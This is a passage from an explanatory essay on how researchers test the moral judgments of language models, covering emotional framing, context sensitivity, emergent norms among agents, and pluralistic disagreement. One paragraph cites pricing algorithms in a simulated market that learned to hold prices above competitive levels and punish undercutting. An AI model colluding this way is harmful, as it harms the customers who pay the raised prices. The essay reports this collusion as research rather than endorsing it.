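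The researchers also used sets of four similar claims, two reasonable and two unreasonable. For example, it is reasonable to expect a boyfriend to pay for dinner because it's an anniversary, but not because you cheated on him. When the researchers added a negative emotion to all four claims, Llama-3.1-8B rated the unreasonable pair above the reasonable one in 20% of the sets. This weakness is mostly limited to small models, since GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash made the same error in only 3–4% of sets, whether the emotion was positive or negative.

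For comparison, four people rated 100 of the descriptions. Their average rating was 3.82 without an emotion, 4.02 with a positive one and 4.07 with a negative one, so they did not show the models' usual pattern. But four people are very few, and they differed widely, with negative emotions lowering one person's average by 0.26 points and raising another's by 0.85. Each person also rated all three versions of a description, while the models rated each version separately, so people could have noticed what was changing and tried to be consistent. No people were tested on the sets of four claims, so there is no human figure to compare with the 20%.

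It is also debatable whether an emotion is an irrelevant detail. Remorse suggests someone recognises a wrong, and most models rated acts done with remorse as more acceptable. If a driver felt joy while speeding past a school, many people would hold the joy against him. A tester who wants to rule out emotional manipulation should attach the emotion to something unrelated, such as the driver's delight at a football result.

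### Changing the circumstances

To be useful as a judge, an agent must let some changes to a case affect its verdict. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) tested how LLMs respond to changes in 302 dilemmas about whether to break a moral rule, such as killing a gang's leader to save hostages. They wrote up to three variations of each dilemma: one that spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, one that described the victims' suffering vividly, and one that replaced strangers with the chooser's family or friends.

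Nearly all of the 22 models became more willing to break the rule, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points. In a survey on 20 of the dilemmas, 132 people also became more willing. Personal relationships moved them most (12.2 points), followed by suffering (10.5) and benefits (8.3), whereas most models responded most strongly to benefits.

A model that agreed with people on the original dilemmas didn't necessarily shift its judgments as people did when the dilemmas were varied. GPT-4o-Mini agreed with the majority view on 65% of the originals, and a small model called OpenHermes on only 35%. Yet OpenHermes matched people's shifts better when the variation concerned benefits (a correlation of 0.52, compared with 0.40 for GPT-4o-Mini) or suffering (0.61, compared with 0.50).

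These figures are too uncertain to rank the two models. With only 20 dilemmas, 65% means 13 matches, with a margin of error of about 21 points, and a correlation below about 0.44 could easily be due to chance. The general point doesn't depend on these figures, since even a crude rule, such as excusing anyone on the way to a hospital, can match people's judgments on a fixed set of cases.

### Norms that don't look human

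The tests so far have used people as the standard. Anagnou and Salge argue that this is a poor way to find out what norms machines have among themselves. Researchers who look for human psychology, such as shared intentions or beliefs about other minds, will find only the norms that depend on it. In one experiment they cite, pricing algorithms in a simulated market learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish undercutting with a temporary price war. A test for guilt or resentment would miss this arrangement, which matters a great deal to customers.

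Anagnou and Salge propose to look only at behaviour, with three tests:

1. Regularity: do the agents become more alike in what they do? If not, there is nothing to explain.
2. Social maintenance: does the pattern disappear when the agents can no longer reward or punish each other? Animals in a dry landscape may all drink at the same pool, but only because there is no other water. A pattern that outlives its enforcement still counts if the group once enforced it.
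3. Several possible outcomes: does the group sometimes settle on a different pattern when it starts again under similar conditions? Trading firms compete to be fastest, and each affects the others' profits, but the race always leads towards the highest possible speed. Anagnou and Salge therefore don't count it as a norm.

The researchers apply the tests to a naming game that others ran with 24 language-model agents. In each round, the agents met in random pairs and each picked one of ten names. Both gained 100 points if they picked the same name and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see only its own last five rounds, but the whole group came to use one name, so the game passes the first test.

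Anagnou and Salge also count the game as passing the second test, because each agent could affect the other's score and the prompt told agents to maximise their points. Strictly, the test requires removing the payoffs and checking whether the shared name survives. The game passes the third test weakly, since different groups settled on different names but favoured some over others. A later study simulated much larger groups and found that, above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. Above it, the convention fails the third test, although each agent is still doing the same thing as in smaller groups.

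By this definition, a norm can exist even if no one can judge a violation. In the naming game, an agent that uses the established name loses as many points as a partner that uses a different one, so the penalty doesn't single out the violator. The definition is deliberately broad, and it suits a regulator who wants to detect price-fixing among algorithms.

Anagnou and Salge's approach doesn't suit people whom an agent judges. A driver fined by a machine can dispute the fine only if they recognise the judgement as one about speeding, danger and excuses. If a network of taxis developed a norm of never giving way to a rival company's cars, behavioural tests could reveal it, but other road users would still judge it by their own standards. Anagnou and Salge can accept this, because they object to defining norms by human capacities, not to comparing machines with people. Their approach is better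 than human comparison for discovering what norms machines keep, but worse for checking how machines judge people.

### When people are the wrong standard

Even then, people often disagree with each other. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, compared ten models with the full spread of human verdicts on 1,618 dilemmas from the same Reddit forum. Each model gave as many verdicts on a dilemma as people had given. For the GPT models, the share of "acceptable" verdicts differed from the human share by 25 percentage points on average, and by about 34 where people were almost evenly split. In those cases, models often gave the same verdict nearly every time, usually "acceptable". If 55% of people accept an act and a model always accepts it, the model matches the majority but differs from the human share by 45 points.

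The models also gave a narrower range of reasons. Their ten most common values, led by autonomy and care, made up 81.6% of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for people's ten most common values.

As with the Knobe effect, a program that predicts public reactions should reproduce the human split, but a program that issues fines should not, because it would fine 45% of the drivers who had done exactly the same thing and let the rest go. When people are divided, it would do better to apply a published policy or pass the case to a person.

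Human judgements also vary for reasons that few people would defend. In an earlier study that Nunes and colleagues build on, people relied more on a rule's purpose when they had to answer within four seconds, and more on its wording when they had to wait 15 seconds. Nunes and colleagues put the same time limits into prompts, although this couldn't change how long a model had to compute. The limits had no effect on the judgements of GPT-4o and Llama 3.2. Those of Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash shifted as people's do, which makes these models more human-like but hardly better judges. The researchers conclude that matching people is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for competence with rules.

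It is also hard to make a model copy a human bias to the right degree. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) prompted a model to feel mild fear, and it refused every gamble, whereas fear only makes people more cautious.

An agent can also be tested without using human judgments as the standard. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) proposes measuring competence by structural conditions before anyone decides which values a model should have. This avoids having to choose which population's judgments to use, and an incoherent judge is unlikely to be a good one. But a program that fined only the drivers of cheap cars could be perfectly coherent, so someone still has to choose the values.

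A tester could separate considerations from biases by asking people about them directly. The tester could tell the students who blamed John more when he was hiding cocaine what had changed their ratings, and ask whether it should have. If most of them withdrew the extra blame, a designer would have good reason not to copy it. But they might stand by it, and some would presumably argue that a worse motive deserves more blame.

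Sauter and Schirmer found that they could raise or lower a model's sensitivity to circumstances by changing its internal state. They suggest that an AI system used in law might need to follow the rules strictly, while a personal assistant might reflect its user's loyalties. Whoever controls that setting decides how far a family emergency excuses speeding. By default, this will be the developer or the city that buys the program. But drivers pay the fines and the speed limit protects pedestrians, so these two groups have a better claim to set the standard, or at least to appeal to a person when the program applies it badly.
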